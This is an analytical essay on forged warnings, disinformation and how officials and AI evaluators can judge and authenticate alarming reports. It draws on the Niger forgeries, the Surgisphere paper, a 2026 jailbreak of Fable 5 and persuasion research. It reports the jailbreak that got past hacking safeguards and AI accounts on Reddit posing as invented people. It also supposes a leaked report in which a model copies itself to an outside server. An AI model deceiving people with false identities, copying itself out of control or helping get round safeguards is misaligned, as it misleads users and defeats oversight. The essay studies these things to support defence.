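A false statement may be only a mistake, and the test is often how the speaker responds to correction. An evaluator has to make correction possible by answering the exact claim and admitting what is true in it. "METR is independent" would be a poor reply to Bass. A better reply would be that Anthropic has never paid METR but does give it valuable credits, and that some of METR's donors have invested in Anthropic. A fair critic could then drop the word "payroll" and keep the rest of the argument. The critics who kept repeating the figure of 22 million tweets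 after the researchers had explained it failed this test.

Gyges and Bak-Coleman do well on all four questions, as far as outsiders can tell. Neither has a known hidden sponsor, Gyges labels his main guess as a guess, and Bak-Coleman asks readers to report errors. Bass is a mixed case. He posted under his own name and offered readers his evidence, which a covert operator would rarely do, but his best-known sentence is false. The Alliance for Securing Democracy does not do well, because it kept its list secret and outsiders could not correct it for years.

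## How a false alarm can lead to bad policy

A forged warning does the most damage when a government acts on it. Officials are most likely to act on weak evidence when the danger is grave, time is short and the source is secret. If the danger is bad enough, even a small chance of it can justify drastic action. Officials with a short deadline can't wait for a second source, and secrecy keeps out the specialists who might spot a mistake. Warnings about AI often meet all three conditions, because the most alarming claims concern cyberattacks or loss of control, companies release new models every few weeks, and much of the best evidence is confidential.

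### The uranium papers

The blog post *Niger Uranium, Some Background II* (2005) describes three reports that a foreign intelligence service sent the CIA in late 2001 and early 2002. They described a supposed deal for Niger, a West African country that mines uranium, to supply Iraq with several tons of yellowcake, a concentrated form of uranium ore. American intelligence agencies later concluded that the story came from forged documents. The CIA had received only reports about the documents, so its analysts could not see the stamps and signatures that eventually exposed the forgery.

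The papers reached the American embassy in Rome in October 2002 through the Italian magazine *Panorama*. A former Italian agent had been selling them, so money was probably at least part of the motive. A State Department intelligence analyst was suspicious on first seeing them. The Christian Science Monitor's *Yellowcake to 'Plamegate'* recounts that one stamp looked odd, and that a companion paper described Iraq and Iran, bitter enemies, planning a joint military campaign from Niger's embassy in Rome.

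The CIA was slower. The State Department warned it about forgery on 12 and 13 January 2003, according to a declassified document released by the Justice Department. A CIA officer discovered only then that the agency had no copy of the papers.

By that time the claim was already in a national intelligence estimate, the agencies' joint assessment for policymakers. In the October 2002 estimate, the agencies wrote that Iraq was "vigorously trying to procure uranium ore and yellowcake". In its *Niger Conclusions*, the Senate Intelligence Committee found that this overstated what the agencies knew. The State Department's analysts had written a dissent on the uranium claim, but in the rush it ended up in a section about aluminium tubes. The agencies also left the department's dissent out of the unclassified summary, according to the Arms Control Association's *Chronology of Bush Administration Claim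 that Iraq Attempted to Obtain Uranium*.

In October, CIA director George Tenet had a similar claim removed from a speech by President George W. Bush. But on 28 January 2003 Bush told Congress that the British government had learned that Saddam Hussein "recently sought significant quantities of uranium from Africa". The committee found that nobody at the CIA had asked the White House to take the sentence out, and that Tenet should have read the speech himself.

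In early February the United States gave the papers to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate. Its experts reportedly recognized them as fakes within hours. Voice of America reported that the experts compared the format, contents and signatures with genuine letters from Niger's government. One letter bore a "childlike" imitation of the president's signature, according to CNN (2003). Another, dated October 2000, was signed in the name of a foreign minister who had left office 14 years earlier.

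The IAEA's head, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the UN Security Council on 7 March that the documents were "not authentic", as reported in Dawn's *ElBaradei debunks proof against Iraq as fake*. Four days later, the CIA wrote in *Iraq's Reported Interest in Buying Uranium From Niger* (2003) that it did not dispute this. The invasion of Iraq began on 20 March.

The United States had held the papers for almost four months before passing them to the IAEA, which exposed them as forgeries. When ElBaradei spoke, American and British troops were already in the Gulf, and their leaders had spent months telling the public that Iraq had forbidden weapons. Leaders in that position can drop one claim and keep the conclusion. Britain kept the claim too, saying it had other intelligence about Iraq's interest in African uranium. An official British review in 2004 judged the claim well-founded, while the IAEA said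 it had received no information that seemed to have any basis other than the forgeries.

The Niger papers carried little weight in the decision for war, and Bush would very probably have gone to war without them. In its *Case Study*, the WMD Commission, which Bush appointed to examine the intelligence failure, traced the mistaken belief in an Iraqi nuclear programme "chiefly" to aluminium tubes. Most agencies thought the tubes were for enriching uranium, but they were probably for rockets. Secretary of State Colin Powell presented the case for war to the UN in February 2003, and the Senate committee found that no draft of his speech had ever included the Niger story. The case also relied on claims about chemical and biological weapons. Almost all the agencies' information about Iraq's supposed mobile biological weapons plants came from one man, code-named Curveball, who had made it up.

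The forgeries were believable mainly because they supported something analysts already thought. The commission found that a reasonable suspicion about Iraq had "hardened into a presumption", and that analysts came to treat contrary evidence as proof of how well Iraq hid things. A forger can more easily deceive people who already hold a belief than people who would have to change their minds. Correcting the record was also slow. In July 2004, 16 months after the IAEA's announcement, the Senate committee noted that neither the CIA nor the Defense Intelligence Agency had published a correction outside its own agency.

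### The Surgisphere paper

Bad data can change policy even when nobody is running an influence operation. On 22 May 2020 *The Lancet*, a leading medical journal, published a study of hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug that President Trump had promoted as a treatment for Covid-19. The study claimed to use records of about 96,000 patients from 671 hospitals on six continents. It reported that patients who took the drug were about a third more likely to die than similar patients who did not. The records came from Surgisphere, a small American company run by Sapan Desai, one of the study's four authors.

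The World Health Organization (WHO) was testing hydroxychloroquine in a large international trial. On 25 May, three days after the study appeared, the WHO announced that it had paused that part of the trial. France then stopped hospitals from using the drug for Covid-19.

Outside researchers quickly found that the study included more Covid-19 deaths in Australia than the country had officially recorded by that date. More than 100 scientists signed a letter asking which hospitals had supplied the data. Surgisphere said its agreements with the hospitals prevented it from sharing the records, and it would not give independent reviewers the full data. The WHO restarted its trial on 3 June. Desai's three co-authors retracted the study the next day, 13 days after publication.

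The direct harm was probably small. The pause lasted nine days, and results announced on 5 June from RECOVERY, a large British trial, showed that hydroxychloroquine did not help hospital patients. But the WHO had interrupted the kind of experiment that could settle whether the drug worked, because of data that nobody outside one company had checked.

RECOVERY's organisers had faced the same alarm in May and handled it better. An independent committee with access to the trial's unpublished results compared deaths among patients with and without the drug, and found no good reason to stop. It didn't need to know whether Surgisphere's records were real. A government that receives an alarming report about an AI model can often make a similar check by asking a safety institute to test the model.

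### How much evidence is enough

Decision theorists have a simple rule for when to act on an uncertain warning. Suppose that acting on a false alarm costs F, that ignoring a real danger costs M, and that the danger is real with probability p. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F, and doing nothing has an expected cost of p × M. Acting is therefore the cheaper choice when:

p > F / (F + M)

If missing a real danger does nine times as much harm as a false alarm, an official should act on any warning that is more than 10% likely to be true. An official who follows this rule will sometimes act on a warning that is probably false, and will be right to do so. People who later call the official gullible because the danger turned out not to exist are judging the decision by its result.

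Now suppose only 1% of the dangers reported to the official are real. The odds that a given danger is real are then 1 to 99, and they must rise to 1 to 9 before the official should act. The evidence must therefore be at least 11 times as likely to appear if the danger is real as if it is not. A leaked document that would appear in 80% of real cases is strong enough only if a similar document would appear in less than about 7% of false ones (80% divided by 11).

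Forged leaks make genuine ones weaker evidence. Suppose an official faces 1,000 possible dangers, ten of them real, and leaked documents appear in eight of the real cases. If they also appear in 2% of the false ones, the official sees about 20 misleading documents, and a given document has about a 29% chance of being right. If a false alarm does one unit of harm and a missed danger does nine, acting on every document leads to about 20 false alarms and two misses, or about 38 units of harm. Ignoring every document would result in 90 units.

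If forgers raise the share of false cases that come with a document to 10%, the official sees 99 misleading documents alongside the same eight genuine ones. Acting on all of them would now result in a loss of 117, so the official does better to ignore them and miss all ten real dangers, even though the genuine documents are as accurate as before. The fakes therefore do harm even if nobody believes them, as in the triage of incident reports.

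The rule also shows how counting one source several times can mislead an official. Suppose each of three reports is four times as likely to appear if the danger is real as if it is not. If the reports are independent, they multiply the odds by 64 and raise a 1% chance to 39%. If all three repeat one source, they multiply the odds by only four and raise the chance to about 4%, well below the threshold. The three early reports on Niger came from a single foreign service. The WMD Commission found a similar problem in the president's daily briefing, where frequent reports on one topic seemed to confirm each other even when they shared a source.

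People will find it harder to agree on how bad each mistake would be than on the arithmetic. Someone who thinks a miss would be 999 times as bad as a false alarm should act whenever the chance that a danger is real is above 0.1%. In the example, 1% of the dangers are real, so this person would act on every danger, even without further evidence. A propagandist can therefore push a government towards action by making a danger look worse, without making it look any more likely.

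Officials can usually check before they act. For the document with a 29% chance of being right, a reliable check would be better than acting at once unless the delay did more than about a quarter of the damage of a complete miss. The check on the Niger papers took hours and the war was months away, so there was no good argument for skipping it.

### The order of June 2026

In June 2026 the American government acted quickly on a warning about an AI model. There is no sign that disinformation was involved. Anthropic at first denied that the warning revealed a flaw in its safety systems, but later accepted that the researchers who raised it had bypassed the model's safeguards. The main dispute was over how much the bypass mattered.

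On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of its Mythos 5 model with added safeguards to stop people using it for hacking. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a "jailbreak" that got past some of these safeguards. According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak on 11 June during a call with White House officials about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, who heard about it the same day.

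At 1 p.m. on 12 June the government told Anthropic it had 90 minutes to take both models down, according to a company source quoted in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). A formal order from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, arrived at 5:21 p.m. It barred all foreign nationals from using the models, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone. Fable 5 was offline by about 10 p.m., little more than a day after Jassy's call.

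The order's legal grounds differed from the reason officials gave for it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that Lutnick cited a rule on military-intelligence uses by countries such as Russia and China, and a law allowing interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. He did not specify which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. He did not mention cybersecurity either, according to Gizmodo's *Feds' Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic's Most Powerful Models*.

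According to *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026), White House adviser David Sacks said that a trusted partner had found a jailbreak and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), a source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to resolve the problem.

Trust was already low. The administration had threatened export controls a couple of weeks earlier, after learning that Anthropic had given a foreign organisation access to an earlier version of Mythos. The White House said the organisation had direct ties to the Chinese Communist Party. The source close to Anthropic said the company had withdrawn access without needing a threat.

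In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic argued that the technique had found only a few minor, already known software flaws. After more thorough testing, it reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several less capable models found the same flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tried could do the same, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5.

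Anthropic had an obvious interest in these results, but it was not alone in its view. Katie Moussouris, head of Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's invitation and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with it. An administration official replied that other models did not pose the same threat because they were less capable than Mythos. That may be true in general, but a demonstration that Haiku 4.5 can reproduce is poor evidence that Mythos's most dangerous abilities had escaped.

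Running Amazon's prompts on a weaker model would have been a quick test, much like RECOVERY's look at its own patients. Anthropic told officials on 12 June that other models could do the same things, but officials had little reason to take the company's word for it. CAISI, the government's own testing centre, was an obvious choice to check that claim. Its researchers later examined the safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that they were extremely strong.

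The government's best defence is that it could undo the order. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 was back the next day. However, ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026) notes that only approved American organisations regained Mythos 5. When an action is easy to reverse, a false alarm does less harm and the threshold for acting is lower. If the jailbreak had been as bad as officials feared, hackers could have used it for as long as officials waited. Anthropic also fixed the problem during the pause. It says its new filter blocks the technique more than 99% of the time, but also blocks more harmless requests.

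The pause still left customers without the models for more than two weeks, and Nolan reported that politicians in France and Britain took the episode as a reason to depend less on American AI. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal institute LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the order was "on very shaky legal ground".

A warning that a well-known chief executive gives to a cabinet member in person is hard to fake. But Axios reported that at least five other companies also called senior officials that Thursday evening and Friday morning. It is unclear whether they had their own evidence or had only heard about Amazon's, in which case the government had only one independent report.

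It is also unclear what would trigger the next order. Adam Gleave, who runs the safety research group FAR.AI, said in Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026) that the process felt "very ad hoc". Anthropic conceded that governments had "no agreed-upon standard for when to act" on a jailbreak. According to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026), the administration had still not published its framework for overseeing advanced models as of mid-October.

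### Claims about a rival's progress

Officials may find a false report about a foreign rival even harder to check than one about an American model. In June, Semafor reported that the government suspected a group linked to China had already used Amazon's jailbreak. Nolan noted that it was unclear what evidence the government had, and Anthropic said that the White House had not raised Chinese access in their talks. Outsiders had no way to tell whether the suspicion was correct.

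The best-known precedent is the "missile gap". After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957, American intelligence agencies predicted that it could have as many as 500 long-range nuclear missiles by the early 1960s. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged the fear by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. American spy planes found no sign of so many missiles, but President Eisenhower wanted to keep the flights secret, so he could not explain publicly why he doubted the gap. John F. Kennedy made the gap an issue in his successful 1960 presidential campaign.

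In September 1961, with better satellite photographs, the agencies cut their estimate of Soviet launchers to between 10 and 25. The true number was about four. The United States was well ahead, but it still deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles. The imaginary gap was only one reason, since the air force had wanted even more missiles, but it had made a big expansion easier to justify. After that buildup, the Soviet Union had a real American lead to catch up with.

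Khrushchev exaggerated his own country's strength, and a government that is behind in AI could do the same to win respect or attract investment. American companies that want less regulation and officials who want bigger budgets would also gain from exaggerated claims that China is about to overtake the United States. If a forged memo about a secret Chinese model persuaded Washington to cut safety testing, Chinese developers might feel they had to cut theirs, and the race described in the memo would become partly real.

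American officials know more about Chinese AI than Eisenhower's critics knew about Soviet missiles. Anyone can download many of the leading Chinese models, and in April CAISI estimated that the best of them was about eight months behind. With that estimate, officials should require much stronger evidence for a claim that China has suddenly taken the lead than they would without it. But CAISI can test only the models it can get, so a false claim about an unreleased model would be much harder to disprove.

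Governments can also overreact to supposed enemies at home. An account like the one that posed as a violent AI doomer could help justify a crackdown on peaceful campaigners.

### Ignoring true warnings

A government that demanded proof before acting would avoid most false alarms but miss many real dangers. American intelligence agencies made both mistakes on Iraq. In November 1990 they judged that Iraq probably could not build a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s, because they had not detected an organised programme. After the Gulf War of 1991 they learned that Iraq had a large one and had been much closer to a weapon than almost anyone expected. The WMD Commission found that this discovery had a major influence on the agencies' later assessments, which wrongly concluded that Iraq had an active nuclear programme.

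That second mistake made people doubt a true warning. In the winter of 2021–22 the United States and Britain warned that Russia was about to invade Ukraine, which it did on 24 February 2022. Before the invasion, several European governments were sceptical, and many people cited Iraq as a reason to distrust American intelligence.

An honest overreaction can make people doubt later warnings, just as an exposed forgery can. If officials come to think they overreacted to Amazon's report, they may respond too slowly to a report of a more serious problem.

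Officials may also receive fewer warnings about real dangers. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes the security researcher Peter Girnus, who argued that Anthropic had invited the order by describing its product as a kind of weapon. Anthropic's statements about Mythos's hacking abilities had given officials reason to take a jailbreak seriously. But if other developers conclude that openness leads to a 90-minute deadline, they will have a reason to keep quiet. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that the order could discourage AI companies from being open with the government about their models. Officials would then know less about the models when they had to judge whether an alarming document was genuine.

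## What such campaigns have achieved, as far as it can be measured

Researchers can measure a campaign by its reach, or by its effect on what people believed, what they did or what governments decided, and a campaign can do well on one measure and badly on the others. The forged Niger papers, for example, led to a sentence in a presidential speech but probably made no difference to the decision for war.

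Reach is the easiest effect to measure but the least informative. The food delivery hoax got tens of millions of views on X, but that includes views from people who scrolled past it or thought it was nonsense. Surveys can measure belief, though many people never act on their opinions. People can also change their behaviour without changing their beliefs. Some schools in Ecuador held a pledge of loyalty because the forged instructions looked official, not because the forgers had changed anyone's opinion of the president.

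Effects on policy matter most and are the hardest to study, since each decision happens once and usually has several causes. The WHO's pause of its hydroxychloroquine trial is an unusually clear case, because the Surgisphere paper prompted it.

Several of the operations that OpenAI exposed in 2026, including the China-linked networks and the International Burke Institute, had little reach, though Dark Clark was the exception. Brandt considers the institute's elaborate infrastructure more notable than its small audience.

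### Russian accounts in the 2016 election

One of the most careful studies of a real operation is *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues, 2023). The Internet Research Agency was a Russian organisation that posed as Americans on social media before the 2016 presidential election. The study combined surveys of 1,496 Americans with the posts that appeared in their Twitter feeds. The polling firm YouGov surveyed them in April 2016 and again just before the election, then asked afterwards how they had voted. Twitter later published a list of the Russian accounts, so the researchers could count how many posts from those accounts each person might have seen.

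Eady and colleagues estimate that 32 million Americans could have seen at least one of the operation's posts in the eight months before the election. But 1% of the respondents, or about 15 people, accounted for 70% of the exposure. In the last month of the campaign, the average feed contained about four posts a day from Russian accounts, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians. Strong Republicans had about nine times as many Russian posts in their feeds as Democrats or independents, so the operation mostly reached people who already favoured its candidate.

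The researchers found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in people's opinions, in how polarised they thought the candidates were, or in their votes. Their central estimate was that the posts had lowered Donald Trump's vote by 0.18 percentage points, with a 90% interval from a fall of 1.15 points to a gain of 0.78. Only about a fifth of American adults used Twitter, so even a gain of 0.78 points among users would have moved the margin in Wisconsin by only about a third of a point, assuming every extra Trump voter had switched from Hillary Clinton. Trump won the state by 0.77 points.

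The study was observational, so people with many Russian posts in their feeds may have differed from the rest in ways the surveys missed. The results also depend heavily on the few people who had most of the exposure. The study covers only Twitter posts, not the emails that Russian intelligence stole from Democrats and released the same year. This gap matters to evaluators because someone attacking METR or AISI might well use stolen documents.

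Eady and colleagues suggest that the operation's largest effect may have been to convince Americans that it had worked. People who believed Russia had swung the election had a reason to distrust the result, whether or not the posts had changed any votes.

### Is the threat from AI overblown?

In 2023, Simon, Altay and Mercier argued in *Misinformation reloaded?* that widespread fears of AI producing a flood of persuasive lies were overblown. They considered whether AI might make misinformation worse by increasing its quantity, improving its quality or tailoring it to each reader. False stories were already plentiful, so producing more would not necessarily lead people to read more of them. According to the Oxford Internet Institute's summary of the paper, *Fears about the impact of generative AI on misinformation are overblown*, higher quality can even make misinformation look less authentic.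 Tailoring a message does little if the recipient pays no attention to it.

Large experiments have since shown that AI systems can be very persuasive in conversation. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with one of 19 models. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, puts the average change in opinion at around ten points on a scale from zero to 100. Among people who talked to GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of the original effect remained a month later.

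Tailoring added less than half a point on average, much as Simon, Altay and Mercier would have expected. Checkable claims had a larger effect, and the models were most persuasive when they filled their answers with them. The methods that made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

A forged evaluation could still persuade readers without the advantage of conversation. GPT-4o was 2.94 points, or 41%, more persuasive in conversation than in a 200-word message, which implies that the message alone moved people by about seven points. A forged technical report would also consist largely of specific claims that look checkable, which seemed to be what made the models persuasive.

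AI can also be more persuasive than professionals. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared leading models with champion debaters and professional canvassers. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, reports that the models moved people's views by about five points more than the humans. The models were also nearly three times as good as canvassers at raising money for Save the Children, but Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, points out that the donations were fractions of a pound.

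*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 people in Britain. A chat of about seven minutes with an AI increased the share who signed a real petition by 12.8 percentage points in the first and 19.7 in the second. The approaches that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. Giving people lots of information was among the best ways to change their opinions but the worst of eight ways to get them to sign. The chats mainly changed the opinions of people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did.

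If this applies to warnings about AI, a forged finding may do more to mobilise people who already fear the technology than to persuade others. The Niger papers were likewise most believable to analysts who already suspected Iraq.

In all these experiments, researchers paid people to be attentive. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion in more ordinary use. They gave 3,160 American voters a chatbot similar to ChatGPT. After four weeks, they secretly instructed some people's chatbots to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation.

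Eight weeks of the hidden campaign moved opinions by 0.05 points on a five-point scale. At the end of the study, people in another group had a single conversation with a chatbot that argued openly against their view, and their opinions moved by 0.49 points. The researchers estimate that if the question had been on a ballot, the hidden campaign would have shifted the vote by one percentage point and the open conversation by 21.

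The hidden campaign failed partly because basic income seldom came up. The chatbot mentioned it in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people it was supposed to persuade never encountered it, even after the researchers added features that encouraged talk about economics. Even those who encountered it shifted their views by only about 0.09 points, probably because a passing remark persuades less than a full argument. People in this group also rated the chatbot as more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

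Evaluators' findings probably come up in everyday conversation even less often than basic income. But that doesn't matter when a minister's aide asks a chatbot whether a supposedly leaked AISI finding is real, because the aide has already raised the subject.

Simon now accepts that AI can persuade people but argues that getting their attention is the hard part. He cites an estimate that, once a campaign has paid to reach people, AI costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional methods, which is a useful but not revolutionary saving. In *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy*, Simon worries more that people will lose trust in institutions because they think AI is corrupting those institutions, even if it is barely doing so.

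Linch thinks present AI systems are more persuasive than an ordinary person but less persuasive than an ordinary professional, because their visible influence on the world is much smaller than experiments suggest. Tadepalli argues that there is no evidence of AI persuasion outside experiments.

One exception is a study, described by Linch, in which Zurich researchers secretly ran AI accounts on a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. The accounts used invented identities, including a rape victim and a trauma counsellor, and were more persuasive than about 98% of the forum's real users. Members of that forum are unusually willing to listen, but they had not signed up for an experiment and did not know they were talking to a machine.

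The lack of other known examples is weak evidence that there are none, because a successful hidden campaign would leave few traces. The UK AI Security Institute's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) lists several known attempts to influence people with AI, but states that these "don't tell us how effective AI-mediated influence might be".

### False claims after a correction

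A false claim can keep affecting how people think after they learn that it is false. In a 1994 experiment, the psychologists Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert had people read messages about a warehouse fire. The readers read early on that a closet had held paint and gas cylinders, and later that it had been empty. Many still used the paint and gas to explain the fire, even though they remembered the correction. They did so less often when the correction came with another explanation, such as arson.

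More recent work found something similar with AI-written text. *Countering AI-Generated Misinformation With Pre-Emptive Source Discreditation and Debunking* reports two experiments with 1,223 participants. A misleading AI-written article affected people's reasoning whether they thought a human or an AI had written it. Warning them beforehand about AI-generated information lowered their general trust in such information but did not significantly reduce the article's influence. Debunking the article afterwards reduced its influence, but only the warning and debunking together eliminated it.

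Corrections did better in a study of conspiracy theories. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had 3,996 Americans discuss a theory they were unsure about with a model that argued either for it or against it. The models could substantially raise or lower belief, and the researchers found no consistent advantage for the truth. But later corrections reversed the increase in belief, and telling the models to use only accurate information made them much worse at promoting the theories.

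Corrections helped in all the experiments, but the results differ on whether the false claim kept some influence afterward. This may be because the experiments used different material, since a mistaken explanation for a fire can shape how someone understands everything else they read about it. For the same reason, an evaluator's denial might work better if it explained what the test had found, but confidentiality can prevent that.

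People in these experiments also saw the correction because the researchers showed it to them. Outside the laboratory, a correction has to compete for attention, and it is often less interesting than the false claim.

### The liar's dividend

Once people know that convincing fakes exist, someone caught doing wrong can call the evidence fake and hope to be believed. The American law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron named this benefit the "liar's dividend".

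*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) reports five experiments with 15,287 American adults. Each participant learned of a real scandal over insensitive or embarrassing remarks by one of four former politicians, two Democrats and two Republicans. Of the participants, 11,820 read about the remarks and 3,467 watched them on video.

In four of the experiments, some participants then saw no response from the politician, while others saw an invented statement dismissing the story as false. One version emphasized how hard it is to know what is true, and another blamed the politician's opponents. Participants then answered questions such as whether they would defend or vote for the politician.

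Two versions of a denial dismissing a written story as fake raised support for the politician by 0.17 and 0.21 standard deviations, a measure of change relative to how widely people's answers vary. Psychologists would call this a small to medium effect. In the first experiment, 44% of people who saw no response said they would not support the politician, compared with 32% to 34% of those who saw a denial. The tactic even worked on supporters of the opposing party.

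After a video, the tactic produced no clear gain in support in three of four tests. In the fourth, in November 2022, blaming opponents raised support by 0.14 standard deviations. This may be because more people had heard of deepfakes (convincing AI-made videos) by then, or because the experiment took place just after an election, when party loyalty may have been stronger than usual.

Part of the gap between text and video may come from the wording of the denials. The politician only had to deny a written story, but had to claim that a video was a deepfake, which is harder to believe. The experiments also took place in 2021 and 2022, before realistic AI video was widely available. People may trust video less now, so a recording may no longer protect a true story as well.

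There is weaker evidence that liars profit because fakes are common, as the word "dividend" suggests. In an experiment with 2,996 people, politicians who called a story about them misinformation won more support than those who apologised, by 0.10 standard deviations. They did not do significantly better than those who simply denied the story, as politicians did long before deepfakes. The effect on belief was also uncertain. In the last experiment, which had the clearest question, 44% of people who saw no response believed that the politician had made the remarks, compared with about 36% of those who saw a denial. Earlier experiments found no clear drop, so some people may have supported the politician while still believing the story.

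On this evidence, evaluation reports are easier to deny than a video of a politician because they are mostly text. Filming a computer screen would not help much, because viewers would still see only text that anyone could have typed. But a developer would find it hard to call a published METR report a forgery, because METR would confirm it was real and the developer has usually read a draft. The developer could more plausibly call the results distorted.

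The dividend is likely to be larger for a genuine leak. If an employee released an internal document showing that a company had hidden a dangerous test result, the company could say that an AI system had written it. Reporters who remember the fake Uber paper would have to take that claim seriously, and an evaluator bound by confidentiality might be unable to contradict the company.

These are guesses, because Schiff and colleagues studied politicians, not AI companies or evaluators. The remarks were fairly mild, and the politicians were no longer in office. A company accused of building something that could kill people might benefit less from a denial, or more if its customers wanted reassurance.

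Falsely claiming misinformation did not lower participants' general trust in the media compared with not responding. This might be less reassuring for a well-regarded evaluator whose report a company calls fake, because such an evaluator has more trust to lose than the media did. Only 23% to 33% of participants who saw no response trusted the media.

In one experiment, a fact-check eliminated a politician's gain from denying a scandal, but that gain was only 0.08 standard deviations. Participants also saw the scandal, the denial and the fact-check almost together. In real life, a fact-check may take days, and some people who saw the denial will never see it.

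### When the audience is small

Most of these studies measure average effects on ordinary people, but an attack on an evaluator may need to deceive only a few officials, journalists or investors. Suppose a forged AISI warning has a 1% chance of persuading any one recipient to act. If an attacker sends it to 50 government offices and each decides independently, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will act. A survey of all 50 would still probably find no measurable change in opinion.

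Officials might be harder to deceive than the average voter, because they have expert staff and can call AISI. They might also be easier to deceive, because they have less time and may face more blame for ignoring a real danger than for acting on a false one. The experiments on voters and paid volunteers cannot show which is true.

Researchers can at least observe investors' decisions directly, through market prices. In April 2013 hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and falsely reported explosions at the White House. The Dow Jones index fell by about 1% within minutes and recovered almost as quickly once the agency denied the story. A survey the next day would have found hardly anyone who still believed it, but investors who sold during the drop had already lost money.

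A campaign can also do damage without changing many minds. Stanford, for example, spent millions of dollars on legal defence against critics of its disinformation research. An evaluator that had to answer subpoenas for three months would test fewer models.

Finally, the known operations may not be typical. Suppose there are 20 operations, 15 careless and five careful, and investigators expose 80% of the careless ones but only 20% of the careful ones. The public would learn of 12 careless operations and one careful one. Careful operations would be a quarter of the total but only a thirteenth of the known cases, so anyone judging from those cases would underestimate how skilled the operators are.

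There is also a bias in the other direction, because an operation that reaches millions of people or changes a policy attracts more investigators than one that nobody reads. This attention is less likely to uncover a forged briefing, which can change a decision without reaching the public.

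## Proving that a document or result is genuine

An official who receives an alarming briefing on AISI letterhead has to determine whether AISI issued it, whether anyone has changed it since, and whether its result is correct. These are separate questions, because a genuine, unaltered report may contain a mistake and a forged one may happen to give a correct result.

Different tools answer different questions, and none answers all three.

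| Tool | Who issued it? | Has it changed? | Is the result correct? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hash (a file's fingerprint) | No | Yes, if there is an earlier hash to compare | No |
| Digital signature | Yes, unless someone stole the key | Yes | No |
| Content credentials (a signed history inside a file) | Yes, if still attached | Mostly | No |
| Protected hardware or a cryptographic proof | Shows which model ran | Yes | Shows that the calculation was done as stated, which is only part of the answer |
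| Repetition by a second evaluator | No | No | Usually the best evidence |

### Hashes and signatures

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint called a hash. The widely used SHA-256 function produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 letters and digits. The same file always gives the same hash, and even a tiny change to the file gives a completely different one. The SHA-256 hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, while that of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same SHA-256 hash, or to work back from a hash to the file except by guessing.

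A hash alone doesn't show who made a file, because a forger can hash a forgery. A digital signature adds that information using a pair of mathematically linked keys. AISI would keep the private key secret and publish the public key. To sign a report, its software would hash the file and combine the hash with the private key. Anyone could then use the public key to check that the signature was made with the matching private key and that the file hasn't changed since, even by a comma. Readers still have to know that the public key is AISI's, so a trusted organisation often issues a certificate confirming who owns a key.

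A signature is not evidence that the signer is honest. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), a proposal for checking AI companies' replies, rejects signed receipts because they come from "the party whose cheating we want to detect".

### Checking a leak against a redacted report

Suppose an evaluator finishes a report and the developer insists on removing some passages. The evaluator saves the full report as a single file, calculates its hash and prints the hash on the front page of the redacted version. It then signs that version and publishes it in several places so that nobody can later replace the hash unnoticed.

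In June an anonymous account posts what it says is the full report, including a passage in which the model copies itself to an outside server. A reporter hashes the leaked file. If its hash matches the one from March, the file is the evaluator's full, unaltered report, and neither the evaluator nor the developer can plausibly deny it.

If the hashes differ, the leak could be a forgery, but it could also be an early draft or a genuine copy that the leaker scanned or saved in another format. The evaluator could settle the question by showing the original to someone both sides trust, such as a judge or a parliamentary committee, who would check it against the hash. Without that hash, a sceptic could suspect the evaluator of writing a harmless "original" in June. The same method would work for a report like METR's redacted assessment of Anthropic.

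The hash can also reveal what the evaluator meant to hide. Suppose the file is plain text and the only thing missing from the public version is a success rate. Anyone with a laptop could fill in every whole number from 0 to 100, hash the 101 versions and find the match in about a second.

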